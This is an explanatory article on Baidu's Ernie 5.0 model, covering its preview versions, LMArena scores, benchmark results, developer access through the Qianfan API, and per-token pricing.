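Baidu has since disclosed more about at least one model. *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), its release page from November, lists 280 billion total parameters, 14 billion active parameters and 33.5 trillion training tokens, and links to the weights.

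Wang and colleagues also don't say which version of Ernie 5.0 they describe, using neither "Preview" nor any of the dated labels. The January version is the most likely, because they published the report shortly after the official release and compare the model with Gemini 3 Pro, which joined LMArena's rankings only after the November unveiling. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Baidu called the January release "an updated version of ERNIE 5.0", so it differed from the November preview. The basic architecture is probably the same in all the versions, since Baidu is unlikely to have pre-trained a model of this size again within ten weeks, but the post-training may well have changed between versions.

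## What changed between the preview versions and ERNIE-5.0-0110?

ERNIE-5.0-0110 scored 28 points higher on LMArena in January 2026 than the first preview had in November, which means voters would prefer its answer to the preview's about 54 times in 100. This seems to be the only improvement between the preview and the official version that anyone outside Baidu measured, and it covers only text. Baidu published neither a list of changes nor the preview's full test scores, so any progress with images, audio and video is only asserted.

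### What Baidu said

At the January launch, Baidu described what Ernie 5.0 could do, but not how it differed from the model people had been using since November. In its financial results, Baidu called the release an updated version but didn't say what it had updated. The technical report doesn't show the differences either, because none of its tables has a column for a preview version.

### How LMArena turns votes into scores

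LMArena scores AI models by fitting a statistical model called Bradley–Terry to all its visitors' votes. The scores are set so that the differences between them predict the actual wins and losses as closely as possible. Two AI models can be compared even if they were never paired with each other, as long as both were paired with some of the same other models.

If one model's score is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is:

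1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

ERNIE-5.0-0110 scores 28 points higher than Preview-1022. Dividing by 400 gives 0.07, and 10^(−0.07) is about 0.851, so the newer version's expected share is 1/1.851, or 54%. It scores only 9 points higher than Preview-1203, for an expected share of 51%, so a user who put the same question to both of those versions would hardly be able to tell them apart.

The scores come from press reports published soon after each version joined the ranking. AIgazine reported the first, Pandaily the second and The Decoder the third. The vote count and margin for 0110 come from AI CERTs' *ERNIE-5.0 cracks global top-10 leaderboard*.

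| Version | Joined the text ranking | Score | Margin | Votes | Reported place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview-1022 | 7 November 2025 | 1,432 | ±13 | 2,132 | Joint 2nd |
| Preview-1203 | 22 December 2025 | 1,451 | Not reported | Not reported | 1st (almost certainly wrong) |
| ERNIE-5.0-0110 | 14 January 2026 | 1,460 | ±9 | 4,813 | 8th |

AI CERTs is not a very reliable source, since it dates the ranking to 12 January, two days before LMArena added the model. But its two numbers are consistent. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so going from 2,132 votes to 4,813 should narrow it from ±13 to about ±9.

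The gain from Preview-1022 to 0110 is larger than chance would easily explain. If the two margins are independent, the margin on the difference is the square root of 13² + 9², or about 16 points. The true gain would then be between 12 and 44 points, which corresponds to 0110 beating Preview-1022 52% to 56% of the time. The 9-point gain from Preview-1203 to 0110 is too small to count as a measured improvement, because the margin for 0110 alone is also 9 points.

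Baidu had tuned Preview-1022 for text, but it hasn't said whether 0110 was also a text version or the general model. If 0110 was the general model, the 28-point gain would be more impressive, because a general model would have outscored one tuned for text on text tasks.

### Why the rank fell while the score rose

ERNIE-5.0-0110 scored higher than Preview-1022 but entered in eighth place rather than joint second, because competing models had improved faster than Ernie. MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, reproduces the top ten of 16 January, in which seven models ranked above Ernie: Gemini 3 Pro and two versions each of Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Arena's log, all seven joined the text ranking between 17 November and 17 December, after Preview-1022's debut.

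The same thing happened again within weeks. Ernie is missing from MUFG's top ten for February, which has four newcomers: two versions of Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and a chat version of GPT-5.2. Grok 4.1 dropped from sixth to tenth. Ernie had been two places below it, so Ernie would have dropped to about twelfth even with an unchanged score.

A rank is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has improved. Scores are better evidence, but comparing them across dates is still imprecise for three reasons.

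First, only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's score would change none of the predictions, and LMArena recalculates the whole scale as votes and models arrive. Second, visitors' questions and the opposing models change over time.

Third, on 13 January, the day before 0110 joined, LMArena finished an overhaul of its data processing that applied its vote filters more consistently. It said that rankings barely moved, but warned that scores might change more for models with few votes. Preview-1022 had few votes and scored 1,432 before the overhaul, while 0110 scored 1,460 after it, so some of the 28-point difference could be due to the new processing.

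In May 2026, LMArena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These chats involve longer and harder prompts. LMArena planned to add such votes from as far back as March, so scores for models active that spring could shift again.

The reported Ernie scores are all from when each version first appeared in the ranking. A better comparison would take all three versions' scores from a single later edition, calculated with the same method and votes. Arena publishes its full history of scores as a dataset, so anyone can look for later revisions there.

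### Did Preview-1203 lead the world?

Pandaily reported on 24 December that Preview-1203 had taken first place on LMArena with 1,451 points, making it the first Chinese model to lead the world. The report also mentioned an earlier tie for second, which must be Preview-1022's November result.

Preview-1203 almost certainly ranked neither first nor second, and by score it was probably eighth at best. The seven models ahead of 0110 in mid-January had all joined the ranking before Preview-1203. Since they were ahead of 0110 at 1,460 points, they were very probably ahead of Preview-1203 at 1,451 a few weeks earlier. BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* (2026) gives early-2026 scores for three of them: 1,471 for Gemini 3 Flash, 1,468 for Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking and 1,467 for Grok 4.1. Each would have had to gain at least 16 points over the New Year for Pandaily to be right.

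Pandaily's own list of the models that Ernie had beaten supports the same conclusion. It includes Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but not the actual leaders, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most likely, Preview-1203 ranked first among Chinese models, as 0110 did in January, and the words "in China" were dropped as the story was repeated. Pandaily had taken it from another site, AIbase. Preview-1203 may instead have ranked first in one category, such as creative writing.

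### Second place in mathematics

The Decoder reported that 0110 came second in LMArena's mathematics ranking, behind GPT-5.2 (High). The next Chinese model after 0110 in the overall ranking was Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7.

The maths result is surprising given Baidu's own tests. In the technical report, Wang and colleagues compared Ernie 5.0 with four rivals on two sets of 2025 contest problems. Ernie scored 89.06 on AIME, a qualifying exam for the American olympiad team, and came fourth of the five. On HMMT, a harder student contest run by Harvard and MIT, it came last with 79.58, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 93.3.

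Both results can be right. Contest solutions are checked against a single correct answer. On LMArena, visitors ask their own maths questions, including a lot of homework, and may vote for the clearer explanation without checking the result. A model that explains ordinary problems well can therefore do better on LMArena than one that solves more olympiad problems. It is unclear whether Ernie's maths improved between versions, because there don't seem to be any reports of how the previews ranked in this category.

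### How far to trust the votes

One objection to LMArena is that it measures taste, since people may favour long, neatly formatted answers over correct ones. LMArena uses "style control" to estimate how much features such as length and formatting sway voters, and removes that effect from the scores. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without this adjustment. Style control can't help when a false answer sounds convincing, since the voter may never discover the mistake.

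Rankings also depend on who votes. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence for a mainly Chinese audience, and its results differ from LMArena's. For a model whose users are mostly in China, a ranking by Chinese voters might be more useful, and Ernie could do better or worse in it. LMArena removes some bad votes, including those from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns and those cast after a model has revealed its identity, but this can't make its voters representative of Baidu's customers.

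The objection most relevant to Ernie is that developers may submit a model anonymously before its release, which lets them try several variants and publish the best result. Anonymous testing was common well before Ernie 5.0. According to LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025), the site had evaluated more than 400 models by April 2025 and had run more than 300 pre-release evaluations.

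If a company tests five equally good variants, whose scores each have a margin of error of ±13 points, and publishes only the highest score, luck alone would raise that score by about 8 points on average. That is nearly the whole difference between Preview-1203 and 0110. Baidu put four dated versions of Ernie 5.0 in the text ranking within ten weeks, but it isn't known how many others it tried.

LMArena defends pre-release testing as giving the public early access to new models. Its "preliminary" tag is also a good safeguard against lucky scores, but the 1,460 points reported for 0110 date from a week before Baidu's launch and so include no later votes.

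### Baidu's slides in November and its tables in February

0110 appeared only in the text ranking, so comparing its vision, audio and video abilities with the preview's requires other sources. The main ones are Baidu's November slides on the preview and the tables in its February report, which probably describe the January release.

VentureBeat named three document and chart tests on which Baidu claimed the preview beat both GPT-5 (High) and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The February tables also include all three tests.

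| Test | What the model does | Ernie 5.0 | GPT-5 (High) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | Reads text in images | 878 | 804 | 866 | 909 |
| DocVQA | Answers questions about scanned documents | 95.45 | 94.16 | 91.43 | 90.70 |
| ChartQA | Answers questions about charts | 87.80 | 78.24 | 84.08 | 89.44 |

The February scores agree with the November claim, but without the preview's own scores, it is unclear whether Ernie improved in between. By February, Ernie did have a new competitor, Gemini 3 Pro, which came out days after the November event. It beat Ernie on two of the three tests, and on 20 of the 22 image and video understanding tests in the report.

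Whether Ernie leads in reasoning about charts depends on the test. VentureBeat described this as an area where Baidu claimed a clear lead, which is true on ChartQA. Baidu's February tables also include CharXiv, a harder test based on charts from scientific papers. On its reasoning questions, Ernie scored 67.1, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67.8 and GPT-5 at 81.1.

Video generation is the one case where the November claim looks stronger than the February result. VentureBeat wrote that the preview had matched or beaten Google's Veo 3 in areas including semantic alignment and image quality. It attributed this to GenEval, but GenEval tests still images and Veo 3 makes videos, so the slide probably showed results from VBench, a video test. On VBench in February, Ernie was ahead on how well a video matched its description (83.40 to 82.49) but behind on visual quality (84.40 to 85.70) and overall (84.20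 to 85.06). Either Baidu retested one of the models, or the November claim was overstated.

Two audio tests also appear in both. On TUT2017, in which a model recognises places such as a park or a train from their background noise, Ernie scored 68.09, the best result in the table. On MMAU, a broader listening test, it scored 80.40, just below Gemini 3 Pro's 80.80. VentureBeat had called the preview's results on these tests competitive, which is too vague to compare with these scores.

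The language results in the February tables support part of what Baidu claimed in November and January. Of 21 tests, Ernie beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16, GPT-5 on 12 and Gemini 3 Pro on 9. It scored highest of the five models on short factual questions in English and Chinese, and on two tests of following several instructions over a conversation. It was weaker at coding, coming fourth of the five on LiveCodeBench, behind GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2.

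### A before-and-after comparison of another kind

The report has columns for "ERNIE 5.0-Base" and "ERNIE 5.0". The base model is the version before post-training, so these columns don't compare the preview with the official release, since the November preview had already been post-trained.

The preview and the January version probably differed mainly in their post-training. In Baidu's audio tests, post-training made some abilities much better and others worse. The error rate in transcribing Chinese meetings fell from 22.85% to 7.36%, and the score for recognising places by sound rose from 57.65 to 68.09. But the score on SD-QA, a set of spoken factual questions, dropped from 86.44 to 77.58. An update between November and January could also have improved one ability while harming another, and a single LMArena text score would not show this.

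### How far to trust Baidu's own tests

Baidu ran the February tests with its own software, ERNIE-Eval, so it could have chosen the tests, settings and rivals that suited it. But the tables show many defeats, including last place on HMMT, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge a "moderate gap" to models such as Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest reasoning problems. Publishing these weaknesses suggests that Baidu wasn't only trying to look good.

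In the language table, every score for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ends in a zero, as if rounded to one decimal place, while most scores for Ernie and Gemini 3 Pro have two decimals. Baidu may have copied the older models' scores from an earlier round of testing or from other publications. If so, the models weren't all tested under the same conditions, and differences of a point or two mean little.

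The test questions may also have been in the model's training data. LiveCodeBench is designed to prevent this by using recent programming problems, and Baidu used those from August 2024 to May 2025. This only works if the training data predate the problems, and Baidu hasn't said when its data end. Anyone with access to the official model could rerun these public tests, which would settle many of the doubts about the February scores but wouldn't recover the preview's scores.

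*Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, was fairly cautious about the preview in November, describing it as level with the top models on some visual tasks but not in the lead on LMArena.

### Independent tests of the preview

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models and combines several results into one index score, tested a preview. Two directory pages that repeat its results, Design for Online's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* and Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*, list an index score of 29.1. Dataconomy also lists 29.2 for coding and 85 for mathematics.

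On the version of the index introduced in January 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 51 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49. The preview was far behind GPT-5.2, but on LMArena that month, 0110 was in the top ten and GPT-5.2 was not. The different versions of Ernie may explain some of this contrast, but the two rankings also measure different things. Artificial Analysis had just replaced three tests that the best models had mastered with harder ones on professional work, recalling facts without guessing, and reasoning. Models don't need much of these abilities to give answers that LMArena visitors like.

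In late 2025 Artificial Analysis seems to have based its maths score on AIME 2025, a test with 30 problems. Baidu reported 89.06 on that test in February. If the 85 is also an AIME 2025 score, the later model did about four points better, which is roughly one extra problem solved. Baidu and Artificial Analysis may have used different settings, so this comparison is tentative.

Artificial Analysis tested "ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview". The name matches one of the undated names on Qianfan, so it is unclear which dated version the firm tested. The model has no score on version 5.0 of the firm's index, the current one, which consists of nine newer tests. Artificial Analysis' *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Previewの知能、性能、料金の分析* lists the model as having no publicly available API. The firm doesn't appear to have tested the official version.

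## How could users and developers get access to Ernie 5.0?

The public could use Ernie 5.0 on Baidu's website and, by the official release, in its phone app. Developers paid to use it through Qianfan. Their programs could send the model text, images and video, but it very probably returned only text, which is less than the word "omni-modal" suggests.

### The Ernie website and app

In November, a reporter for VentureBeat (2025) had to choose Ernie 5.0 from the website's menu, so the preview was not the default, at least for that account. The web version was free, according to *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*.

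The phone app's App Store listing suggests that the app offered the preview too. In the listing, Baidu calls "文心 5.0 Preview" its latest release and says users can switch to it as they like. The listing also advertises a group-chat feature for the New Year, so Baidu probably wrote it between December and the Chinese New Year in mid-February, then left it unchanged for months. If Baidu wrote it before 22 January, app users had the preview before the official release.

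The app is free to download, but Baidu sells packs of "energy points" (能量值) inside it. Baidu doesn't explain in the app's listing what the points pay for or whether chatting with Ernie 5.0 uses any.

Neither Zheng's article nor the other launch reports cover whether Baidu made Ernie 5.0 the default at the official release. The offer to switch models in the app suggests that users could still choose a model from a menu.

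It is also unclear what kind of account people needed, since Baidu's announcement and the App Store listing don't mention registration. Baidu told Apple that the app may collect contact information, a category that includes phone numbers and email addresses, and link it to a user's identity. This is compatible with sign-up by phone, but it doesn't show that Baidu required a phone number or that the number had to be Chinese.

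People outside China could at least install the app. Apple offers it in the Danish App Store, where Baidu has confirmed that it complies with European Union law. The description is entirely in Chinese, although Apple lists the app's language as English. VentureBeat is American, so its reporter probably used the website preview from outside China, but the reporter didn't specify what kind of account that required.

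| | Preview | Official release |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Yes | Yes |
| Phone app | Probably | Yes |
| Choosing the model | From a menu on the website | Probably from a menu; default unknown |
| Cost to the public | Free on the website | App free to download, with optional purchases |
| Account or phone number | Not stated | Not stated |
| Use from outside China | Probably possible on the website | App available in at least one European store; sign-up rules unknown |

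### The 200 million monthly users

Two days before the official release of Ernie 5.0, Baidu announced that the Ernie Assistant in Baidu Search had 200 million monthly users. This figure does not measure use of Ernie 5.0, because a monthly user is normally anyone who opens a product at least once in a month, whichever model answers.

The figure predates the official release, so it can't include anyone who used that version. Ernie 5.0's audience could also have been larger than the figure, since people could use the model on the Ernie website without opening the assistant. Baidu doesn't appear to have published a number of users for Ernie 5.0 itself.

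Two other figures could cause the same confusion because Baidu announced them in the same press release as the preview. The figure of "more than 20 million users" refers to GenFlow, Baidu's general-purpose agent. The 625 partners, including Samsung, Honor and vivo, were using Baidu's AI search through an API.

### A Qianfan request, step by step

A developer needs an account and a key before sending the first request. After that, every request follows the same pattern:

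1. **Account.** The developer signs up for Baidu's cloud and enables Qianfan there, as described in OpenClaw's *Qianfan*, a guide for users of the OpenClaw agent software.
2. **Key.** The developer creates an API key in the console. One key can cover Qianfan's models, its app-building tools and Baidu's other AI services, and the developer chooses which of these it may use. The program includes the key in the header of each request, after the word "Bearer".
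3. **Model name.** The request has a field called "model". The examples in Baidu's English guide use two old models, ernie-3.5-8k and ernie-4.0-turbo-8k. For Ernie 5.0, the developer would write ernie-5.0 instead, according to LLM Reference's *Using ERNIE 5.0 on Baidu Qianfan*.
4. **Messages.** The request also has a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A "system" message gives general instructions, "user" messages hold the questions, and "assistant" messages hold the model's earlier answers.
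5. **Reply.** Baidu's servers return the answer along with a count of the tokens used.

The model takes earlier messages into account only if the program sends them again with each new question. Baidu counts those messages as input every time, so a question costs more in a long chat than in a short one.

Qianfan's API format is compatible with OpenAI's, so a developer with software written for OpenAI's models can often switch to Qianfan by changing only the server address, key and model name, and can leave just as easily.

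Baidu's *LLM API*, the documentation for its developer site AI Studio, describes the reply most fully. AI Studio's API runs on Qianfan. Besides the answer, the reply includes an identifier for tracing problems and the reason the text ended. A reason of "length" means the model reached its output limit, and "content_filter" means Baidu cut or replaced part of the answer.

A separate safety flag runs from 0 to 4. At 1, the conversation may continue. At 2, the program may show the answer but must then end the conversation. At 3, it must not show the answer, and at 4, it must remove text already on the screen. Another number identifies which message caused the problem. A company building a customer service chatbot on Qianfan would have to write code to handle all of these cases.

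AI Studio gave each developer a million free tokens, but its documentation does not list Ernie 5.0 among the models. The latest date in the documentation is 30 June 2025, more than four months before the preview, so Baidu may have added Ernie 5.0 without updating the page, and some of the details above may differ for that model.

### Using tools through the API

Suppose a developer wants Ernie to answer questions about the weather. The request includes the name of a weather-lookup function, a description of what it does, and the inputs it needs, such as a city. If the model calls the function, it returns the function's name and a value for the city instead of an answer. The developer's program looks up the weather and sends back the result, labelled with the call's identifier. The model then writes its answer. Because the developer's program runs the function, the developer can check or refuse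 any call.

AI Studio's version of the API also has a "tool_choice" setting. The value "auto" lets the model decide whether to call a function, "required" makes it call at least one, and "none" tells it not to call any. If Qianfan supported this setting for Ernie 5.0, developers could have tried it as a fix for the November tool-calling bug, in addition to rephrasing their prompts.

ModelCompare's *ERNIE 5.0*, a page in a catalogue of AI models, lists tool calling among the model's features but not structured output (answers in a fixed format that a program can read). LLM Reference uses one label for both tool use and JSON, a common format for structured output. Developers who depended on structured output would have had to test it.

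### Which model name to use

Developers could find Ernie 5.0 under three names. Qianfan's list included ernie-5.0-thinking-preview and ernie-5.0-thinking-latest when ToolNavs described it in November. LLM Reference associates the third name, ernie-5.0, with the 22 January release. AI/ML API, a company that resells access to models, says on its *ERNIE 5.0* page that the "latest" name followed Baidu's newest version, while the preview name stayed fixed.

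| Model name | Version it most likely pointed to |
|---|---|
| ernie-5.0-thinking-preview | A preview, though Baidu did not say which dated version |
| ernie-5.0-thinking-latest | The newest version of Ernie 5.0 at the time of the request |
| ernie-5.0 | The official release |

ModelCompare lists the preview's name under "ERNIE 5.0" with the January release date. Baidu may have redirected the preview name to the official model after the launch, but more likely ModelCompare merged the two.

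"Latest" was the riskiest choice for a finished product because Baidu could update the model behind it. A developer could test an app in November and find in January that the same code produced different answers. The name ernie-5.0 was probably safer, but it has no date, so Baidu could update that model too. According to the AI Studio documentation, each reply includes a model ID. Saving the ID would help a developer investigate a sudden change if it was more specific than the name in the request.

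### Context window, output limit and rate limits

ToolNavs reported that Qianfan's November list gave the context window as "64K or 128K", without making clear which size applied to which model name. The later catalogues all give 128K, which Artificial Analysis equates to about 192 A4 pages.

LLM Reference lists a maximum output of 65,536 tokens, and ModelCompare lists the same limit as 64K. That is more than five times the 12,288 tokens Baidu allowed for the Ernie 4.5 models on AI Studio, and enough for a short book. The context window normally has to hold both the request and the answer, so a maximum-length answer would leave half the window for the request.

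Ernie 5.0 also writes out its reasoning before it answers. Baidu listed a separate limit of 16K tokens for this reasoning in two Ernie 4.5 models, but it isn't clear whether Ernie 5.0 had one too. If its reasoning counted towards the 65,536-token allowance, a hard question could have used up much of that allowance before the answer began.

A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens a customer may send in a given time. LLM Reference notes that Baidu documents rate limits for Qianfan, but neither LLM Reference nor ModelCompare gives one for Ernie 5.0. A company expecting heavy traffic would have needed to get this figure from Baidu before committing to the model.

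ModelCompare also gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 1 January 2025. Baidu has not confirmed this date, which may be only an estimate because it is so round.

### What could go in and what came out

Baidu advertised Ernie 5.0 as accepting and producing text, images, audio and video, but Artificial Analysis and ModelCompare list the API version as accepting only text, images and video, and producing only text.

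| | Text | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's description of the model | In and out | In and out | In and out | In and out |
| Catalogue entries for the API | In and out | In | In | Neither |

*Baidu's Multimodal Bids* and AI/ML API list all four media as both inputs and outputs, but neither is good evidence that a developer could get a picture or a voice recording back from Qianfan. AI/ML API's wording is close to Baidu's own, and *Baidu's Multimodal Bids* describes Ernie 5.0 in general.

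Baidu's documentation fits the narrower list. Its English guide from April 2026 describes generating text, "deep thinking", and understanding images and video. The API reference on the same site has a page for text generation but none for generating images, video or sound. On AI Studio, chat answers are returned as text. Developers who wanted pictures had to send a different kind of request to a different model, Stable Diffusion XL.

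Sending pictures to a model, however, is fairly simple. In an example from Baidu's Chinese Qianfan guide, the user's message has three parts: the question and two image links. The example uses Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but the format would probably be much the same for Ernie 5.0.

So the API very probably produced only text. Wang and colleagues describe in the technical report how the model generates images, video and speech, but Baidu could have tested those abilities internally without selling them. Both November model names also include the word "Thinking", so Baidu may have offered developers only the version intended for reasoning in text.

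It is harder to tell what Ernie 5.0 does in the app because the app has far more features than the API. Baidu advertises video calls, short comics, videos made from a single sentence, and answers to questions about photos. Users can also speak to the app in dialects such as Cantonese and get spoken answers in dialect. But an app can use different models for different tasks, and Baidu doesn't specify which model does what. The only strengths it attributes to Ernie 5.0 in the listing are creative writing and following difficult instructions, both text skills, so users can't tell whether Ernie 5.0 generated a video they made in the app.

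### Two reports that seem to rule out an API

Developers had been able to call the Ernie 5.0 preview on Qianfan since November, and Zheng reported that they could use the official release there too. The Decoder was therefore wrong, or at least worded its report badly, when it wrote in January that Ernie 5.0 was "only available at ernie.baidu.com". It may have meant that people could use the model only on Baidu's own service and couldn't download it, since its next sentence is about Baidu not publishing the weights.

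The other report, Artificial Analysis' note that the Thinking Preview had no public API, dates from the second half of 2026. *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, the firm's page comparing companies that offer the model, lists no providers. These entries describe one preview at the time the firm updated its pages. They don't show that there was no API in November 2025 or cover the official release. In late June 2026, LLM Reference still listed Qianfan as the only way to use Ernie 5.0.

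The preview also has no provider on Opper, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models with one key. Opper says it keeps its page, *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*, as a record of the release. Baidu may have withdrawn the preview after the official version replaced it, as would be normal, but neither Artificial Analysis nor Opper gives a reason.

### Developers outside China, and resellers

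Baidu runs an English-language version of Qianfan with its own server address, but OpenClaw's guide uses the mainland Chinese address. Developers following online instructions therefore have to check which version the instructions are for. The two versions may also offer different models.

The English service may not have helped much for anyone who wanted Ernie 5.0. Baidu's *describe-support-models* (2026), documentation from August, explains how a program can look up the models included in a subscription plan for overseas teams. The sample response lists three GLM models and four DeepSeek models, but none of Baidu's own. Baidu warns that the real list changes, and customers who paid by the token may have had a different selection. Still, an overseas team couldn't assume that a Baidu subscription included Ernie 5.0.

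Developers could also use Ernie 5.0 through resellers. A developer opens an account with the reseller and sends requests to its servers, which forward them to the company that runs the model. In *Baidu ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview API 接口、模型参数 & 代码示例*, the reseller WCode tells developers to change the server address and key in their existing OpenAI software, and they don't need a Baidu account.

The drawback is that another company handles the data and sets its own prices. The reseller may also use different model names, or stop offering a model that Baidu still provides. Developers using a reseller can't easily check which version of Ernie they are using.

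### What closed weights ruled out

The Decoder wrote in January that Baidu hadn't published Ernie 5.0's weights "yet", but LLM Reference still listed them as unreleased in June.

A hospital or bank that had to keep its data on its own computers therefore couldn't download Ernie 5.0 and run it there. Baidu's closest alternative that November was the far smaller ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking, which reads text and images and runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, as VentureBeat reported.

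VentureBeat described this as a two-track approach, with free models to download and paid access to a more capable one. Being unable to download Ernie 5.0 probably mattered little to most customers, since few could have afforded the hardware to run it.

Closed weights were a bigger problem for people who wanted to check Baidu's claims, though outsiders could still test the model's answers. Opper's page lists the individual test results behind the preview's overall score from Artificial Analysis, including 85% on AIME 2025, 84% on a test of customer service with tools, and 25% on a set of difficult command-line tasks. The AIME result confirms that the preview's maths score and the one Baidu reported in February came from the same contest. On LiveCodeBench, the preview scored 81%, higher than the 76.21 in Baidu's later table. The most likely explanation is a different selection of problems.

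Outsiders couldn't inspect the model itself, though. If Baidu switched off the November preview, nobody else could run it again to measure how much the January release had improved.

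## What did Ernie 5.0 cost?

Developers paid Baidu ¥0.006 per thousand input tokens and ¥0.024 per thousand output tokens to use Ernie 5.0, or about $0.85 and $3.40 per million. VentureBeat reported these prices for the November 2025 preview, and the official release doesn't seem to have changed them. Requests with more than 32,000 input tokens very probably cost about two-thirds more per token.

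These prices applied only to the API. Lim (2025) reported in *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product* that Baidu had announced its chat service would be free from 1 April 2025. The service was still free in June 2026, when ByteDance began selling subscriptions to its rival app Doubao, according to DoNews' *文心升级、豆包收费，AI告别“唯流量论”* (2026).

### Input, output and reasoning

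Input is everything in the request, including instructions, documents and earlier messages, and output is everything the model writes. Ernie 5.0's output cost four times as much per token as its input. The price lists have no separate rate for pictures or video, so Baidu presumably converted them to tokens and charged for them as input.

The model's reasoning very probably counted as output. The reseller WCode gives a sample reply to a request that said only 你好 ("hello"). Its token count lists 16 input tokens and 483 output tokens, of which 308 were reasoning. The total is 499, the sum of input and output, so the output figure includes the reasoning. At Baidu's rates, this exchange cost about ¥0.012, compared with ¥0.004 without the reasoning.

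Google charges for reasoning the same way. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists one output price for "response and reasoning".

Resending earlier messages raises the cost of a long conversation. If a user asks 20 questions of 200 tokens each and gets answers of 800 tokens, the program sends 194,000 input tokens in all, although the user wrote only 4,000. The conversation costs about ¥1.55, excluding any reasoning, and ¥1.14 of that pays for old messages. Some providers discount repeated input. Google, for example, charges a tenth of the normal price for it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. LLM Reference lists such discounts when they are available, but lists none for Ernie 5.0.

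### The higher rate above 32,000 tokens

VentureBeat reported only one pair of prices. The evidence for a second, higher pair comes from two resellers, WCode and 302.AI. Both list one rate for inputs of up to 32K tokens and another for longer inputs. 302.AI's page, *ernie-5.0-thinking-latest* (2025), has a column for Baidu's "official price".

| Price per million tokens | Input up to 32K | Input above 32K |
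|---|---|---|
| WCode's own price | ¥6.25 in, ¥25 out | ¥10.50 in, ¥40 out |
| Baidu's price according to 302.AI | $0.86 in, $1.43 out | $1.43 in, $5.71 out |
| Baidu's most likely price | ¥6 in, ¥24 out | ¥10 in, ¥40 out |

At seven yuan to the dollar, 302.AI's figures for long inputs come to almost exactly ¥10 and ¥40. WCode's are the same or slightly higher, as one would expect from a reseller that adds a small margin. Two companies that work in different currencies therefore point to the same rate, which is good evidence even though neither of them is Baidu. (The $1.43 for output after a short input is almost certainly a mistake.)

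The higher rate probably applied to the whole request, not just to the tokens above 32K, since the output price also depended on the length of the input. Google Cloud states this rule for its own long requests. If Baidu did the same, a request with 32,000 tokens in and 2,000 out cost ¥0.24, while one with 33,000 in and 2,000 out cost ¥0.41. Developers slightly over the limit would then have saved money by shortening their documents.

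The limit was also low, at a quarter of Ernie 5.0's context window. Gemini 2.5 Pro becomes more expensive only above 200,000 tokens. DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* gives a threshold of 272,000 tokens for OpenAI's late-2026 models.

### Did the price change after the preview?

In late June 2026, five months after the official release, LLM Reference listed Ernie 5.0 at $0.89 and $3.54. Both prices are slightly higher than in November, but they match ¥6 and ¥24 at about 6.78 yuan to the dollar. The same exchange rate fits the prices of other Ernie models in LLM Reference's catalogue, so the dollar had probably weakened while Baidu's yuan price stayed the same.

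A listing from August looks more like a price rise. AnotherWrapper's *ERNIE 5.0 Pricing* (2026), a price-tracker page that cites Baidu's international price page, gives $1.40 for input and $5.60 for output as of 30 August. Those prices would be about 65% higher than the November dollar prices.

AnotherWrapper's prices are much more likely to be the rate for long inputs than a price increase. At 7.14 yuan to the dollar, ¥10 and ¥40 come to $1.40 and $5.60. AnotherWrapper lists only one pair of prices per model, so it may have listed the higher pair and left out the lower one. Baidu would also have had little reason to raise the price of Ernie 5.0 that summer, because it was already selling the newer Ernie 5.1 for less.

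Judging by LLM Reference's June figures, however, the exchange rate in August was not 7.14. Baidu may have set its dollar prices months earlier and not changed them. It could also have charged international customers a single, higher price, but then the exact match with the long-input rate would be a coincidence.

### What two typical requests cost

A request with 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, such as a question about a report of 6,000 to 8,000 English words, costs ¥0.108, or about one and a half US cents. The input costs 10 × ¥0.006 = ¥0.06 and the output costs 2 × ¥0.024 = ¥0.048.

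With 100,000 tokens of input and the same output, the higher rate applies. The input costs 100 × ¥0.010 = ¥1.00 and the output 2 × ¥0.040 = ¥0.08, for a total of ¥1.08, compared with ¥0.648 at the lower rate. If Baidu applied the higher input rate only to the tokens above 32,000, the total would be about ¥0.95.

A developer could have avoided the higher rate by splitting the 100,000 tokens into four requests of 25,000, each with a 500-token answer. The four requests would have cost ¥0.648 in total, a saving of 40%. But each would have contained only a quarter of the material, so splitting would work for translating a book but not for finding contradictions between its chapters.

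### Ernie 5.0 and Baidu's cheaper models

Ernie 4.5 Turbo cost ¥0.0008 per thousand input tokens and ¥0.0032 per thousand output tokens in November 2025, so Ernie 5.0 was 7.5 times as expensive. The shorter of the two requests would have cost ¥0.0144 with Turbo.

Turbo was a cut-price version, though, so the gap is larger than the price increase between generations. LLM Reference's *Baidu Qianfan Models* lists the original Ernie 4.5 at $0.59 and $2.36, so Ernie 5.0 cost only about 50% more. X1.1 may be a fairer comparison because it also writes out its reasoning. At $0.15 and $0.59, it cost about a sixth as much as Ernie 5.0, the most expensive of the ten models listed.

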